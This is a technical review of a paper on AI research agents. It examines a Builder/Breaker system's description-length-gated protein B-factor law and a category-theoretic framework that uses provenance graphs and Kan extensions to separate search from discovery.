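At stage 0, the Builder fitted a minimal formula based on local fluctuation. The next batch contained chains with loose ends, and the Builder added terms for the exposed ends and for the slow mode. These terms cut the bits needed to encode the data by 48.1 but added 39.1 bits to the model, so the revision passed narrowly, by 9 bits.

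The third batch added adenylate kinase, a standard example of a hinged protein, in its open and closed shapes. The bacterial enzyme has 214 residues and the batch added 428, exactly twice that number, so the evidence about hinges seems to come from one enzyme in two shapes. The Builder dropped the terms for chain ends and rewrote the formula around collective motion.

In the last stage, the Builder made 144 proposals and the gate accepted 16. The accepted steps lowered the total from 2,354.1 bits to 2,016.5, a fall of 337.6 bits. About 283 of those bits only brought the search level with the stage 2 formula it already had, which would have scored about 2,071 bits on the same data after refitting. The search also tried four features and removed three, keeping a product of two quantities.

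R² fell from 0.68 to 0.41 over the last two stages, which looks like failure. Wang and Buehler argue that R² is the wrong yardstick here because the four values describe different sets of proteins, each harder than the one before. If R² had to rise every time, they add, the Builder would have a reason to keep adding terms for every unusual protein. They are right that the values don't form a learning curve. The gains in bits allow a fairer comparison. Under the bell-curve code, they imply roughly these values of R² for the old and new formulas on the same data:

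| Stage | Old formula, refitted | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Every revision improved the fit, though the last two only slightly. Those two also shortened the formula, which accounts for 14.4 of the 37.3 bits gained at stage 2 and 10.3 of the 54.3 bits gained at stage 3.

### The final formula

The accepted law is

B̂ = −0.1332 + 0.2239 · s · max(m + 2.2678, 0)

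B̂ is the predicted B-factor on the normalised scale. The softness score s is the logarithm of the residue's compliance, normalised within the chain. The logarithm stops a few extremely soft residues from dominating the fit. The movement score m is the size of the residue's displacement in the slowest mode, normalised in the same way.

Wang and Buehler call the product "mode-conditioned compliance" and interpret it to mean that a residue's softness matters most when the residue also takes part in the protein's largest collective movement. The table gives the formula's predictions for three kinds of residue.

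| Residue | s | m | Predicted B-factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, moves strongly in the slow mode | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Soft, moves little in the slow mode | 1 | −1 | 0.15 |
| Stiff, moves strongly in the slow mode | −1 | 1 | −0.86 |

The first two fit the interpretation, since the same softness gives a much higher B-factor when the residue joins the collective movement. The third is odd. Its prediction would be −0.42 if that stiff residue moved little in the slow mode (m = −1), so the formula predicts a lower B-factor for a stiff residue when it moves more. Wang and Buehler write only that movement in the slow mode is "insufficient" without softness, not that it lowers the B-factor.

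This is hard to explain mechanically. An atom on a rigid domain moves when the domain swings, however firmly its neighbors hold it. Compliance already includes that swing, because the slowest mode is one of the terms in C. The formula therefore distinguishes residues with the same total softness by how much of it comes from the slow mode. A larger share raises the prediction for residues softer than average and lowers it for stiffer ones. Adding the two scores would not produce this reversal.

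### How much of it is new

The "max" in the formula only takes effect when m falls below −2.2678, which is close to the lowest value in the data. For nearly every residue, you can simply multiply out the product:

B̂ = −0.133 + 0.508 s + 0.224 s·m

The 0.508 s term is the old GNM prediction on a logarithmic scale. The interaction term, s·m, is new, and its coefficient is less than half as large. For a residue with average movement in the slow mode, m is zero, so the new term vanishes.

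Wang and Buehler count the law as a single feature, although written this way it has two. Both forms have three fitted constants. In their code, an extra feature adds about 34 bits on average, while adjusting a threshold adds almost none. The shift of 2.2678 brings in the main GNM term without counting it as a separate feature, so part of the law's brevity comes from how the code assigns bits to formulas.

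The constants also imply that s and m are correlated. The normalised B-factors average zero, and a least-squares fit with a constant term must reproduce that average, so the average of s·m must be 0.1332/0.2239, or about 0.59. This average is the correlation between s and m, because both scores have mean zero and standard deviation one within each chain. Soft residues tend to be the ones that move in the slowest mode, as in the row of three.

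Because the two scores overlap so much, s·m behaves partly like s². The product might therefore improve the fit because B-factors rise with softness along a curve, and not because collective motion plays a special role. Fitting s and s² to the same data would separate the two explanations, but Wang and Buehler report no such fit. Even with this overlap, the odd case above could be fairly common. If the two scores followed a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.59, about 15 per cent of residues would be stiffer than average yet move more than average in the slow mode.

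Hinges are another difficulty for the new law. A residue at the hinge of the slowest mode barely moves in that mode, so its m is near the minimum and the second factor of the product is close to zero. The prediction then stays near −0.13, slightly below the chain's average, no matter how soft the hinge is. Calmodulin, a protein that detects calcium in cells, has a flexible hinge at residues 65 to 85, and Hayes and colleagues show that the ordinary GNM underestimates the B-factors there. If calmodulin's slowest mode bends there, the new law can't correct the underestimate. It is better suited to the large domains on either side of a hinge.

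### How strong the evidence is

All four R² values come from the same data that the Builder used to fit and choose the formula. Wang and Buehler say these are not scores on a shared held-out set. They call the last batch a "mixed validation slice", but those 480 residues were part of the evidence for the final search. No further batch followed, so the Breaker never tried to break the final law.

The system could easily have scored the existing formula on each new batch of proteins the Breaker picked, before refitting anything. That would have given three tests on unseen proteins, and a fourth batch would have tested the final law. Wang and Buehler report only the comparisons after refitting. These compare the coefficients fairly, but only the new formula's structure comes from a search that included the latest batch.

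Studies of B-factor prediction show that unseen proteins are a harder test than unseen residues. *Weighted Hodge Laplacians on Manifolds with Boundary* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.862 between predicted and measured B-factors when the test residues come from proteins in the training data, and 0.524 when whole proteins are held out. *Commutative Algebra Learning for Protein Flexibility Analysis* (2026) also finds a clear drop on all its datasets. *Multiscale Topology-Regulated Nonlinear Dynamics for Protein B-Factor Prediction and Single-Cell Type Classification* (2026) reports an average correlation between 0.50 and 0.56 for held-out proteins, depending on protein size.

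Predictions can correlate respectably with measured values and still be inaccurate. *Protein B-factor modeling with local magnitude* (2026) compares its models with a baseline that always predicts the average B-factor of the training set. On held-out proteins, the models have larger typical errors than this baseline because they get the scale wrong, even though they get the pattern partly right.

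The Builder/Breaker law is less prone to these problems than models with dozens of inputs. It has only three constants, which 1,171 residues are enough to estimate fairly well, and it predicts the pattern within a chain instead of the absolute scale. Its weakness is the small number of proteins. The dataset in *Weighted Hodge Laplacians on Manifolds with Boundary* has about 74,000 residues from 346 proteins, an average of 214 per protein. At that average, 1,171 residues would come from only five or six proteins. The Breaker also chose them for their difficulty, so they are not representative of proteins in general.

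With so few proteins, the choice of proteins can easily affect the result more than the formula does. *Fast and Anisotropic Flexibility-Rigidity Index* (2014) lists the GNM's correlation for each of 365 proteins, including 0.34 for a chain of 342 residues and 0.76 for one of 128. The corresponding R² values are about 0.11 and 0.57, which differ by far more than the 0.03 or 0.04 between the last two Builder/Breaker formulas.

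#### Residues that are not independent

Neighboring residues in a chain share most of their contacts, and refinement programs often restrain bonded atoms to have similar B-factors, so errors at neighboring residues tend to be similar. If a code treats residues as independent, it counts such an error several times and exaggerates the evidence from a better fit. The two shapes of adenylate kinase add to the problem because they have the same sequence and similar local structure.

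The final gain of 54.3 bits is about 0.05 bits per residue. If the 1,171 residues carried only as much information as 117 independent ones, the 44 bits from better fit would shrink to 4.4, while the 10.3 bits from the shorter formula would not change. The gate would still accept the law, but mainly because its formula is shorter.

The first revision is more fragile. Its terms for chain ends saved 48.1 bits on the data but took 39.1 bits to specify, so the gate would have rejected them if the residues provided even a fifth less evidence than their number suggests. The Builder discarded those terms one stage later.

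Choosing the best of 144 formulas adds a smaller bias, because the best one will look somewhat better than it is. A rough correction is the number of bits needed to identify it, about 7, which is too little to cancel the gain by itself.

#### Comparison with the ordinary network model

Researchers usually report the GNM's accuracy as a correlation averaged over many proteins. The square root of the final law's R² is 0.64, which is on the same scale. The published GNM averages are as follows.

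| Proteins | Average correlation | Square of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 364 of varied size | 0.565 | 0.32 |
| 39 at better than 2 Å resolution | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 111 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 12 at better than 1.3 Å resolution | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The first figure is from Hayes and colleagues. The second is from *Coevolving residues inform protein dynamics profiles and disease susceptibility of nSNVs*, which also cites an earlier average of 0.59 for 113 structures. The last two are from *Generalized spring tensor models for protein fluctuation dynamics and conformation changes*.

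The law's 0.64 is a little above all of them. However, the GNM results involve no fitting beyond an overall scale, whereas the Builder chose and fitted its law on the same proteins used to score it. The law also scores well below the best fitted methods. Hayes and colleagues report 0.673 for an earlier method based on how densely atoms pack around each residue, and 0.751 for their own, which uses 15 geometric features. Neither method gives a formula as short as the Builder's, and Wang and Buehler were looking for a compact law, not the highest score.

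These averages come from different proteins, so they can't show how much the slow mode contributes. That would require the score of log-compliance alone on the same 1,171 residues, which Wang and Buehler don't report. The nearest substitute is the refitted stage 2 formula, with an R² of about 0.37, but it already included terms for collective motion. If log-compliance alone also reached about 0.37, the slow mode would add very little to a model from 1997, whereas a score of only 0.30 would make the case for the interaction much stronger.

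Wang and Buehler list a public repository for the run, lamm-mit/BreakingTheWorld, which they say contains the code, logs and generated artifacts. Someone could use these to make the missing comparison without having the agents search again. They would fit three regressions to the existing residues, one with s alone, one with s and s², and one with the accepted product, then test all three on chains that neither agent has seen.

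## How the paper describes research in a fixed vocabulary

ScienceClaw recorded how its agents produced each result but had no formal account of the vocabulary they worked in. The first half of Wang and Buehler's framework formally defines a vocabulary and describes the research that can happen while it stays the same.

### The four parts of a regime

The paper defines a regime b as a tuple (S_b, Γ_b, V_b, L_b). S_b is the schema, Γ_b is a grammar of rules for combining artifacts or pieces of a model into larger ones, V_b is the gate, and L_b is an optional measure of description length. In Builder/Breaker, the grammar determines how a formula may combine features, and the gate compares bit counts computed with L_b.

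The artifact state at time t is a functor I_t: S_b → **Set**. The regime and the state can change independently. For example, a researcher changes only the state when she downloads another protein structure, and only the regime when she replaces an MDL gate with an AIC gate.

### The provenance graph as a category

The *category of elements*, written ∫I, is a standard construction in category theory that turns a filled-in database into a single graph. Its objects are pairs (A, x), where A is a type and x is an artifact of that type. An arrow from (A, x) to (B, y) is an operation f: A → B with I(f)(x) = y.

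The database with two chains and two contact graphs gives four objects:

(PDBChain, 4AKE), (PDBChain, 1AKE), (ContactGraph, G₁), (ContactGraph, G₂)

Apart from the four identities, the example has two arrows, both labelled "build". One goes from 4AKE to G₁ and the other from 1AKE to G₂. No arrow goes from 4AKE to G₂, because building from 4AKE gives G₁. This is the example's provenance graph, which links each result to its source by the operation that produced it.

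Arrows compose to represent longer histories. If "fit" turns G₁ into a formula M₁, the category also contains the composite arrow from 4AKE to M₁, which links the formula directly to the raw data. A second functor, the projection, sends each artifact to its type and each arrow to its operation. Spivak describes the construction as throwing the boxed-up data into one big space, with the projection recording which box each item came from.

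*Relational Foundations For Functorial Data Migration* (2012) proves that the tables and the graph with its projection are equivalent descriptions, so this conversion loses no information. The equivalence holds only for graphs in which every artifact has exactly one outgoing arrow for each operation that its type allows.

Real research records often break that condition. Suppose a second agent repeats "build" on 4AKE. If the software identifies the result as the existing G₁, the category of elements does not change, so the replication is not recorded. If the software gives the result a new identifier, as ScienceClaw does for every run, then 4AKE has two contact graphs and "build" is no longer a function. Wang and Buehler also allow relations, which covers the second case, but they prove their later results only for functions between sets. The schema can record the replication in the first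 case only if it has a type for runs, so that each run is an artifact too.

### Updates and refinements

Within a regime, the system repeatedly applies an update Φ_b. The update reads the current artifacts, chooses operations that fit them, proposes new artifacts, applies the gate and returns the next state. A program that reads one ledger of artifacts and writes another is enough to do this. Mathematically, the update is an *endomap*, a map from a collection to itself.

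Wang and Buehler want more than this. They want Φ_b to be an *endofunctor*, a functor from a category to itself, so they need arrows between artifact states. These arrows are *refinements*. A refinement α: I → J sends each artifact in I to an artifact of the same type in J, under two conditions. Distinct artifacts must stay distinct, and the operations must agree:

J(f)(α_A(x)) = α_B(I(f)(x)) for every operation f: A → B and every x in I(A)

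In words, carrying an artifact into the new state and then applying an operation gives the same result as applying the operation first.

Adding a third chain and its contact graph to the example is a refinement. Deleting G₁ is not, because G₁ would then have nothing to map to. Merging 4AKE and 1AKE because they have the same sequence is not a refinement either. The merged record would stand for both the open and the closed shape, and "build" would have to send it to two different graphs.

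Refinements preserve old histories. If I contains an arrow from x to y labelled f, then I(f)(x) = y, and the equation above gives J(f)(α_A(x)) = α_B(y), so J contains the corresponding arrow. Wang and Buehler conclude that the old provenance graph embeds in the new one, so a query about where an artifact came from still returns its original lineage.

An update is an endofunctor if it also acts on refinements. Whenever J refines I, Φ_b(J) must refine Φ_b(I), in a way that respects identities and composition. Wang and Buehler translate this into conditions on the software:

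- Artifacts have stable identifiers.
- Each tool declares its input and output types.
- Each artifact lists its parents.
- The ledger only grows, or states explicitly that one artifact supersedes another.
- Failed and retried calls leave a status record.
- The software never silently merges or deletes an accepted artifact.

According to the paper, a refinement can be pushed through the update when these conditions hold. The conditions ensure that each ledger in a single run contains the one before it, but the endofunctor condition is stronger because it requires comparing what the program would do from two different starting points.

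A program can meet all six conditions even if its result from a larger starting ledger does not refine its result from a smaller one. For example, a program could add one formula, fitted to every contact graph in the ledger. If the ledger starts with only G₁, the program adds a formula fitted to G₁. If it starts with G₁ and G₂, the program adds a formula fitted to both. The first formula has no counterpart in the second result, because the only formula there has different parents. The second result therefore does not refine the first unless the gate declares the two formulas equivalent, which the definition permits.

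Builder/Breaker has the same difficulty because it also fits its formula to all the proteins collected so far. Wang and Buehler say that it comes closest to the strict model if one looks only at accepted formulas and accumulated evidence, not at every proposal. Even accepted formulas, however, depend on all the evidence. This is good scientific practice, since more evidence should sometimes change the conclusion, but it makes "endofunctor" a poor description of any system that chooses the best model for all its data.

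### Randomness and steps with several inputs

An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same ledger, so its next state is not a function of the current one. Wang and Buehler therefore treat Φ_b as a relation or a *stochastic kernel*, which assigns each state a probability distribution over next states. Suppose an agent has a 0.7 chance of adding an acceptable formula in each cycle and otherwise leaves the ledger unchanged. The chance that the ledger still has no formula after two cycles is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Composing two kernels generalizes this calculation by multiplying the probabilities of the two steps and summing over every possible intermediate state.

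An arrow in a category has only one source, so steps with several inputs need a different extension. A *multicategory* allows arrows with a list of sources, φ: (A₁, …, A_k) → B. The provenance graph then becomes a hypergraph, in which a single edge can join the contact graphs G₁ and G₂ to a formula fitted to both. Two ordinary edges would lose information, because they could also mean that someone obtained the formula twice, once from each graph.

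Both devices are standard, and Wang and Buehler treat randomness in a single paragraph. *Towards Schema-based Learning from a Category-Theoretic Perspective* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) gives both devices a larger role. It uses a multicategory to describe how units of an agent's knowledge combine, and kernels to describe how those units behave in an uncertain environment. It presents the work as a structural program, not a finished system.

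### What repeated updates can never produce

Wang and Buehler then state three observations about a fixed regime.

**Observation 1.** However many times the system applies Φ_b, every artifact it holds has a type in S_b. The starting state is a functor on S_b, and Φ_b turns any functor on S_b into another one. By induction, the state is still a functor on S_b after n updates, so it has artifacts only at the types of S_b.

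**Observation 2.** By definition, an update is verified exactly when it preserves earlier provenance and passes the gate. If it loses provenance, the system can no longer express some chain of accepted artifacts. If it fails the gate, it breaks the regime's rule for acceptance.

Observation 3 is that no number of updates in a fixed regime can produce an artifact that requires a new type, operation, gate, grammar rule or class of tool. The claim about types follows from Observation 1. The rest follows because the other items are part of the regime, which stays fixed during the updates. Producing such an artifact requires a verified change of regime or some equivalent way of generating a schema.

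None of the proofs requires Φ_b to be an endofunctor, and the first requires only that the update return another state on the same schema. The observations therefore hold despite the difficulty with functors. They also hold for random updates, provided that every possible next state is a functor on S_b.

The three observations are true because of how Wang and Buehler define their terms, just as a program that makes only legal chess moves will never make an illegal one. They acknowledge this, writing that the observations "unpack what is already forced" by a fixed schema, refinements and a declared gate. The observations can still help an engineer, because an artifact of an undeclared type in the ledger means that either the schema has changed or the software has a bug.

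The breadth of the types determines how much Observation 1 rules out. A schema might have two types, "dataset" and "model", and one operation that fits a model to a dataset. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity are both models, so a system that moved from one to the other would only add a row, and the move would count as search. ScienceClaw's general types, such as "synthesis", are just as broad.

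A strict grammar can restore some of the lost distinctions. If Γ_b allows only sums of features, a formula that multiplies two features needs a new rule, and therefore a new regime. But many research agents write their own code. If the grammar accepts any program in a general-purpose language, a single regime already contains every model a computer can run, and Observation 3 excludes very little.

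New types can also appear without any new idea. *Functorial Data Migration* shows this with a single table of people's names, social security numbers and salaries. A designer can split it into two tables, one with the numbers and one with the salaries, and add a column in each that points to the matching row of the other. With the right equations, the one-table and two-table schemas are equivalent and can hold the same data. Yet the two-table schema has a type that the one-table schema lacks, and by Observation 1, work in the one-table schema could never produce a row of that type.

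The observations therefore do not support one of the paper's larger claims. Wang and Buehler suggest that the difference between search and discovery explains why scaling up a fixed model differs in kind from building a system that can revise its vocabulary. But Observation 1 does not limit what a more capable model could put into a broad type such as "model" or "report". The difference matters only if someone chooses types that match real scientific distinctions, preferably before the run. Wang and Buehler say that engineers choose the schemas for current systems, and they list learning a good schema from data as an open problem.

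### Comparison with knowledge graphs and provenance records

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as links between entities, often in a format called RDF, where each fact is a triple of subject, predicate and object. Wang and Buehler present their "knowledge–computation graph" as a generalization of this structure. It combines the regime, the artifact state and its provenance with an optional layer for public discussion. It becomes an ordinary knowledge graph when the schema is fixed and the gate, grammar, description lengths and discussion are ignored.

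A knowledge graph can hold all of this data. Spivak shows that the category of elements becomes a set of RDF triples if you write one triple for each arrow, such as (4AKE, build, G₁). *Algebraic Property Graphs* (2019) describes the same conversion and reports that Uber used more idiomatic versions of it for its own schemas and data.

Unlike a plain graph, a category can include equations between paths, such as the rule about departments and their secretaries. A protein schema could require that building a contact graph directly from a chain gives the same result as extracting the coordinates first and building the graph from those. A graph built from outdated coordinates would violate this equation. Wang and Buehler declare no equations in their example schema of chains, contact graphs and formulas, but they say a future version of the platform could check that provenance diagrams commute,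 meaning that such paths agree. Until then, the category constrains the data little more than a graph with typed edges would.

Provenance software is a closer comparison. The usual standard, W3C PROV, links data to the activities that used or generated it and to the people or programs responsible. Each activity has its own node, so a repeated run is recorded even when the result is identical. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents by recording prompts, responses, model settings and decisions. Its test case is a workflow under development for a metal 3D printer, where an agent's decision about one layer influences its decision about the next. If a decision turns out to be wrong, an engineer can trace it back to the prompt and sensor data behind it, and forward to the layers it affected.

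Wang and Buehler argue that workflow provenance keeps the links from inputs to outputs but not the full structure of gates and rejections. That is a fair criticism of basic records. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) similarly notes that these records can show which task used which output but not why the workflow took that path. A gate record helps explain the path because it includes the rule, the candidates and their scores.

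Other frameworks can record much of this without category theory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey led by Yiqi Wang of the University of Southern Queensland, defines a typed provenance graph with nine relations. "Invalidate" marks an item as no longer usable but leaves it in the record, and "update" links a new version to the one it replaces. Two others, "support" and "contradict", have no counterpart in PROV. They matter because an artifact can influence a conclusion without justifying it, as when an agent acts on a false memory. An arrow in the category of elements records only that an operation turned one artifact into another, so the MIT framework has to rely on the gate and the discussion layer to determine whether an artifact supports a conclusion.

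Yiqi Wang and colleagues also leave their vocabulary of nine relations open to additions. A tenth is warranted if it answers a question that no combination of the nine can answer, and if the rule for deciding whether it applies does more than refine an existing rule. People apply this test when they design the framework, whereas Wang and Buehler enter the change of vocabulary in the research record, with a map that shows where each old artifact went.

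## How the paper defines and measures a change of vocabulary

A laboratory that adds a table to its database must decide what happens to the data already there. Wang and Buehler include that decision in their definition of discovery. Let I be the artifacts accepted under the old regime b, and I′ those accepted under the new regime b′. A *verified regime transition* from b to b′ consists of a map between the schemas and a map between the artifacts, which together must meet four conditions.

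### The two maps and the four conditions

The *schema map* is a functor u: S_b → S_b′. It maps each old type to a type in the new schema, and each old operation to an operation or sequence of operations in the new schema. In the simplest case, the new schema contains the old one unchanged, and u maps each old type and operation to its copy there.

The *preservation map*, ρ: I → u*I′, sends every old artifact to its counterpart in the new database. The target, u*I′, is the new database seen through the old schema, with the new tables and columns hidden. This is the pullback Δ_u of *Functorial Data Migration*. The map must agree with the operations, so if the old database lists G₁ as the contact graph of 4AKE, the new one must list the counterpart of G₁ as the contact graph of the counterpart of 4AKE.

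The conditions are:

1. The schema map keeps different types and different operations apart, unless the transition openly records that it splits, merges or recodes a type.
2. The preservation map keeps different artifacts apart and preserves their provenance.
3. If the old gate accepted the old state, the new gate accepts what becomes of that state in the new regime.
4. The new gate accepts the new state as a whole.

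In a regime that measures description length, the old material must also take no more bits to state than it did before, or the transition must include the increase as a recoding cost.

The second condition rules out some changes that look harmless. Suppose two chains have the same contact graph, and a designer adds an operation "recover" from ContactGraph to PDBChain with the equation recover ∘ build = id. Under the new schema, chains with the same graph must be equal, because "recover" returns only one chain for each graph. No preservation map can keep the two chains distinct, so the change is not a verified transition.

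Wang and Buehler call a transition *nontrivial* if the new regime has a type, operation, gate, grammar rule or class of tool that the old one could not generate, or if the new state contains accepted artifacts beyond those obtained by transporting the old ones.

### Transport, worked by hand

Transport is the left Kan extension, the operation that stacked two tables of names and salaries in Spivak's example. Wang and Buehler use the standard formula for its value at a type A′ of the new schema:

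(Lan_u I)(A′) = colim I(A), over all arrows uA → A′

A *colimit* glues sets together, and here the calculation has two steps.

1. Find every arrow g in the new schema that leads from an old type A to A′. For each one, and for each artifact x of type A, write down the expression g(x).
2. Treat two expressions as the same element if the old database already links them. If f is an old operation from A to B, and g leads from B to A′, then (g ∘ f)(x) is the same element as g(y), where y is the result that the old database records for f on x.

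Mathematicians call the list of arrows in the first step a *comma category*. The list includes identity arrows, so old artifacts stay in the old tables. If the new schema adds no arrows between old types, the old tables do not change.

Take the database with two chains, 4AKE and 1AKE, and their contact graphs, G₁ and G₂. Suppose the laboratory starts to pull proteins apart and measure the force, and adds a type PullingTest. Each test has a column "sample" that names the chain it was done on, so the new arrow goes from PullingTest to PDBChain. No arrow goes the other way. The first step finds nothing to write down, and

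(Lan_u I)(PullingTest) = ∅

*All Concepts are Kan Extensions* (Lehner, 2014) works through the same situation with directed graphs. A directed graph has a table of edges and a table of vertices, and each edge points to the vertices where it starts and ends. If you begin with a set of vertices and no information about edges, the left Kan extension is the graph with those vertices and no edges.

Suppose the laboratory instead adds a type called Spectrum. A spectrum is the list of stiffnesses that the Gaussian Network Model calculates from a contact graph, so the new operation, "diagonalise", goes from ContactGraph to Spectrum. Two arrows lead from old types to the new one.

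| Old type | Arrow to Spectrum | Expressions |
|---|---|---|
| ContactGraph | diagonalise | diagonalise(G₁), diagonalise(G₂) |
| PDBChain | diagonalise ∘ build | (diagonalise ∘ build)(4AKE), (diagonalise ∘ build)(1AKE) |

The old database records that "build" sends 4AKE to G₁ and 1AKE to G₂. The second step therefore merges the two expressions for 4AKE and G₁, and likewise those for 1AKE and G₂. Two elements remain:

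(Lan_u I)(Spectrum) = {diagonalise(G₁), diagonalise(G₂)}

These are placeholders, like "T1-001.Salary" in Spivak's table. Transport establishes that each graph must have a spectrum, but someone still has to calculate the numbers.

#### Reading off the residual

The *comparison map* ρ̄: Lan_u I → I′ replaces each placeholder with the real entry, so that you can see how much of the new database the old one accounts for. It sends an expression g(x) to the entry in column g for the counterpart of x in the new database. Two expressions for the same element always give the same entry, because ρ agrees with the operations. The map involves no further choices, since Lehner proves that maps of this kind out of Lan_u I correspond one to one with maps from I to u*I′. This correspondence is called an *adjunction*.

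Suppose the new Spectrum table has three accepted rows, Λ₁, Λ₂ and Λ₃. The first two are the spectra of G₁ and G₂. A researcher copied the third from an article that did not include the structure behind it, so no graph in the database leads to it. The comparison map reaches Λ₁ and Λ₂ and misses Λ₃. The *residual* at a type is whatever the map misses:

R(A′) = I′(A′) \ im(ρ̄_A′)

Here the residual is {Λ₃} at Spectrum and empty at the other two types. In the first example, a single accepted pulling test P₁ would be residual, because transport supplies no tests.

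### Proposition 4 and the cost in bits

Wang and Buehler present Proposition 4, the *Kan obstruction*, as their first result that does more than unpack definitions. For a verified regime transition:

1. If no arrow leads from an old type to A′, then (Lan_u I)(A′) is empty, and every accepted artifact of type A′ is residual.
2. The artifacts that transport does supply form an artifact state of their own inside I′. The residual artifacts need not.
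3. If the new regime has a measure of description length that can be applied to one state given another, the *discovery cost* of the transition is L_b′(I′ | im ρ̄), the number of bits needed to state the new database for someone who already has the transported part.

The PullingTest calculation proves the first part. With no arrows, there are no expressions for the comparison map to act on, so its image is empty.

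For the second part, suppose the comparison map sends an element z to an artifact y. The map preserves operations, so it sends h(z) to h(y) for any operation h of the new schema. The transported artifacts are therefore closed under every operation, as an artifact state must be. The residual is not closed in the first example, because P₁ is residual but its "sample" entry is 4AKE, an old chain.

The third part is a definition. If the code is additive, the additional description length equals L_b′(I′) − L_b′(im ρ̄). For example, with a code that uses 300 bits for each spectrum, Λ₃ would add 300 bits and the other two spectra would add none. If the code also assigns a positive length to every artifact that transport cannot supply, the additional description length must be positive at any isolated type that contains at least one artifact.

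The result is correct but rather modest, since it amounts to saying that a table with no incoming columns stays empty until someone adds data to it. Spivak had also described the surrounding procedure in his 2013 textbook. He considers a scientist whose way of thinking about a subject changes over time, leaving data in a series of schemas, and proposes pushing each batch of data forward to the latest schema "in the freest possible way". Wang and Buehler added the gate and the explicit preservation map, and used the leftover artifacts to measure discovery.

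The paper does not report a discovery cost for either of its systems. It distinguishes the cost in Proposition 4 from the protein run's gains in bits. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026) adds that the residual measures the extra bits a revision needs and does not show that the old regime was incapable of the result. An artifact can be residual simply because nobody had yet used the old methods to produce it.

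A residual artifact does not have to be true. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) contrasts the residual with the gap between the support a claim requires and the support its evidence provides. A botched pulling test that passes the gate is as residual as a sound one, and it could require more bits.

### Longer histories and old evidence

By Proposition 6, two successive changes of schema can be treated as one. If (u, ρ) leads from b to b′, and (v, σ) leads from b′ to b″, then following the first with the second is also a verified regime transition. To find the final counterpart of 4AKE, you map it to its counterpart in the second database, then map that to its counterpart in the third. Transporting the data in two stages gives the same result as transporting it in one. Wang and Buehler use this to treat the four-stage protein run as a single move from the first formula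 to the last.

The proposition assumes that the gates are *hereditary*, meaning that a gate that accepts a transported state also accepts the smaller transported states inside it. An MDL gate may not be hereditary. For example, it could accept a formula when 1,171 residues justify its length but reject the same formula when only the first 122 are present. The composite transition is then verified only if someone checks it directly.

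Residuals also do not simply add up over successive steps. Suppose the laboratory measures P₁ for 4AKE and later adds a simulation that correctly reproduces the pulling test for any chain. P₁ was residual at the first step, but it is not residual over the two steps together, because an arrow from PDBChain leads to it in the final schema. This seems reasonable, but it means that a later addition can reduce the measured size of an earlier discovery.

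Under Proposition 7, every artifact from the old regime has exactly one counterpart in the new state, with the same identity and provenance, and old evidence stays accepted if the transition declares it so. Both statements follow from the second and third conditions. Old models have less protection. When a new formula beats an old one, the system may retract the old one, provided it marks that formula as superseded and keeps the record. Readers can therefore still look up why the group once believed that local softness was a sufficient explanation.

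This is in some tension with the third condition, which requires the new gate to accept the whole transported state. If the old formula is an artifact in that state, the gate has to accept the formula it has just replaced. The simplest solution is for the software to store the formula and its status separately. The gate can then accept the record that researchers once held this formula but reject the formula as a current model. Without something like this, the definition would exclude cases in which a new theory overturns an old one.

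#### Operations with several inputs

Proposition 8 extends the obstruction to operations with more than one input. For example, a new operation "compare" might take two contact graphs and list the contacts on which they differ. An ordinary category has no arrow for a two-input operation, so by Proposition 4 the type ContactDifference would look isolated, and every comparison would be residual even though the database already holds both graphs.

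In a multicategory, transport supplies one element for each pair of inputs: compare(G₁, G₁), compare(G₁, G₂), compare(G₂, G₁) and compare(G₂, G₂). The new type is isolated only if no operation, whatever its number of inputs, leads to it from old types. Wang and Buehler count the operation itself as new schema content. Where the code permits, they divide the discovery cost into separate parts for artifacts and operations.

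The paper mainly applies its proposition to the product of softness and movement in the protein law. Taken literally, the proposition applies a two-input operation to every pair, so 1,171 softness scores and 1,171 movement scores give 1,371,241 products. Only 1,171 of these combine two scores for the same residue, and the schema needs an extra rule to pick them out.

### Does this make novelty objective?

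According to the paper's abstract, the framework separates retrieval, search and discovery "without subjective novelty". This is appealing because nobody has to judge how surprising or important a result is. You compare two schemas, transport the old data and see what is left over. However, both parts of this test have problems.

#### A downloaded file is also residual

Suppose the researcher downloads a third chain and builds its contact graph G₃. Her schema doesn't change, so u is the identity. Lehner notes that a Kan extension along the identity returns the original functor, so transport supplies the two old chains and the two old graphs. The third chain and G₃ are residual. If the gate accepts them, all four conditions hold, and the download counts as a nontrivial regime transition under the second clause. But Wang and Buehler call adding an object of a known kind retrieval. They also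 acknowledge that, for the types already linked to old ones, the residual of 480 residues in the last protein transition is just the newly revealed data.

The size of the residual isn't a reliable guide either. In this example, one downloaded file produced two residual artifacts, and would have produced three if the schema had included spectra, even though a computer can work out all but the first.

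The residual registers new data even when there is no new idea. It also makes the opposite and more serious error of missing a new idea that draws only on old data. Without Λ₃, the Spectrum table in the earlier example would hold only the spectra of G₁ and G₂. Transport would account for both, so the residual would be empty, even though the laboratory now works with a kind of quantity it did not have before. Much theoretical science is like this. Kepler, for example, found his laws of planetary motion largely in observations that Tycho Brahe had already made.

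The distinction between search and discovery therefore depends on the first clause. That clause is too broad on its own, because a designer can satisfy it by adding an empty table that nobody ever uses. A stricter definition would require both a new part of the regime and at least one accepted artifact that depends on it. The spectra would then count, but the downloaded file and the unused table would not. Wang and Buehler's definition joins its two clauses with "or", so all three count.

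#### The modeller chooses the schema

Even the stricter definition depends on what the designer declared at the start. Suppose one laboratory creates a PullingTest table in January and leaves it empty, while another creates the table in June, on the day of its first test. Both pull the same protein and get the same result, P₁. The result counts as a discovery in the second laboratory, because it comes with a new type and a new operation, but not in the first, where it adds a row to an existing table. The residual at PullingTest is {P₁} in both cases, so it does not distinguish them.

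The residual can change if the designer reverses an arrow. Suppose the laboratory has tested both chains, with results P₁ and P₂. It can record which chain each test used, or it can treat pulling as an operation that turns a chain into a test result.

| Declared operation | Transport supplies | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| sample: PullingTest → PDBChain | nothing | P₁ and P₂ |
| pull: PDBChain → PullingTest | pull(4AKE) and pull(1AKE) | nothing |

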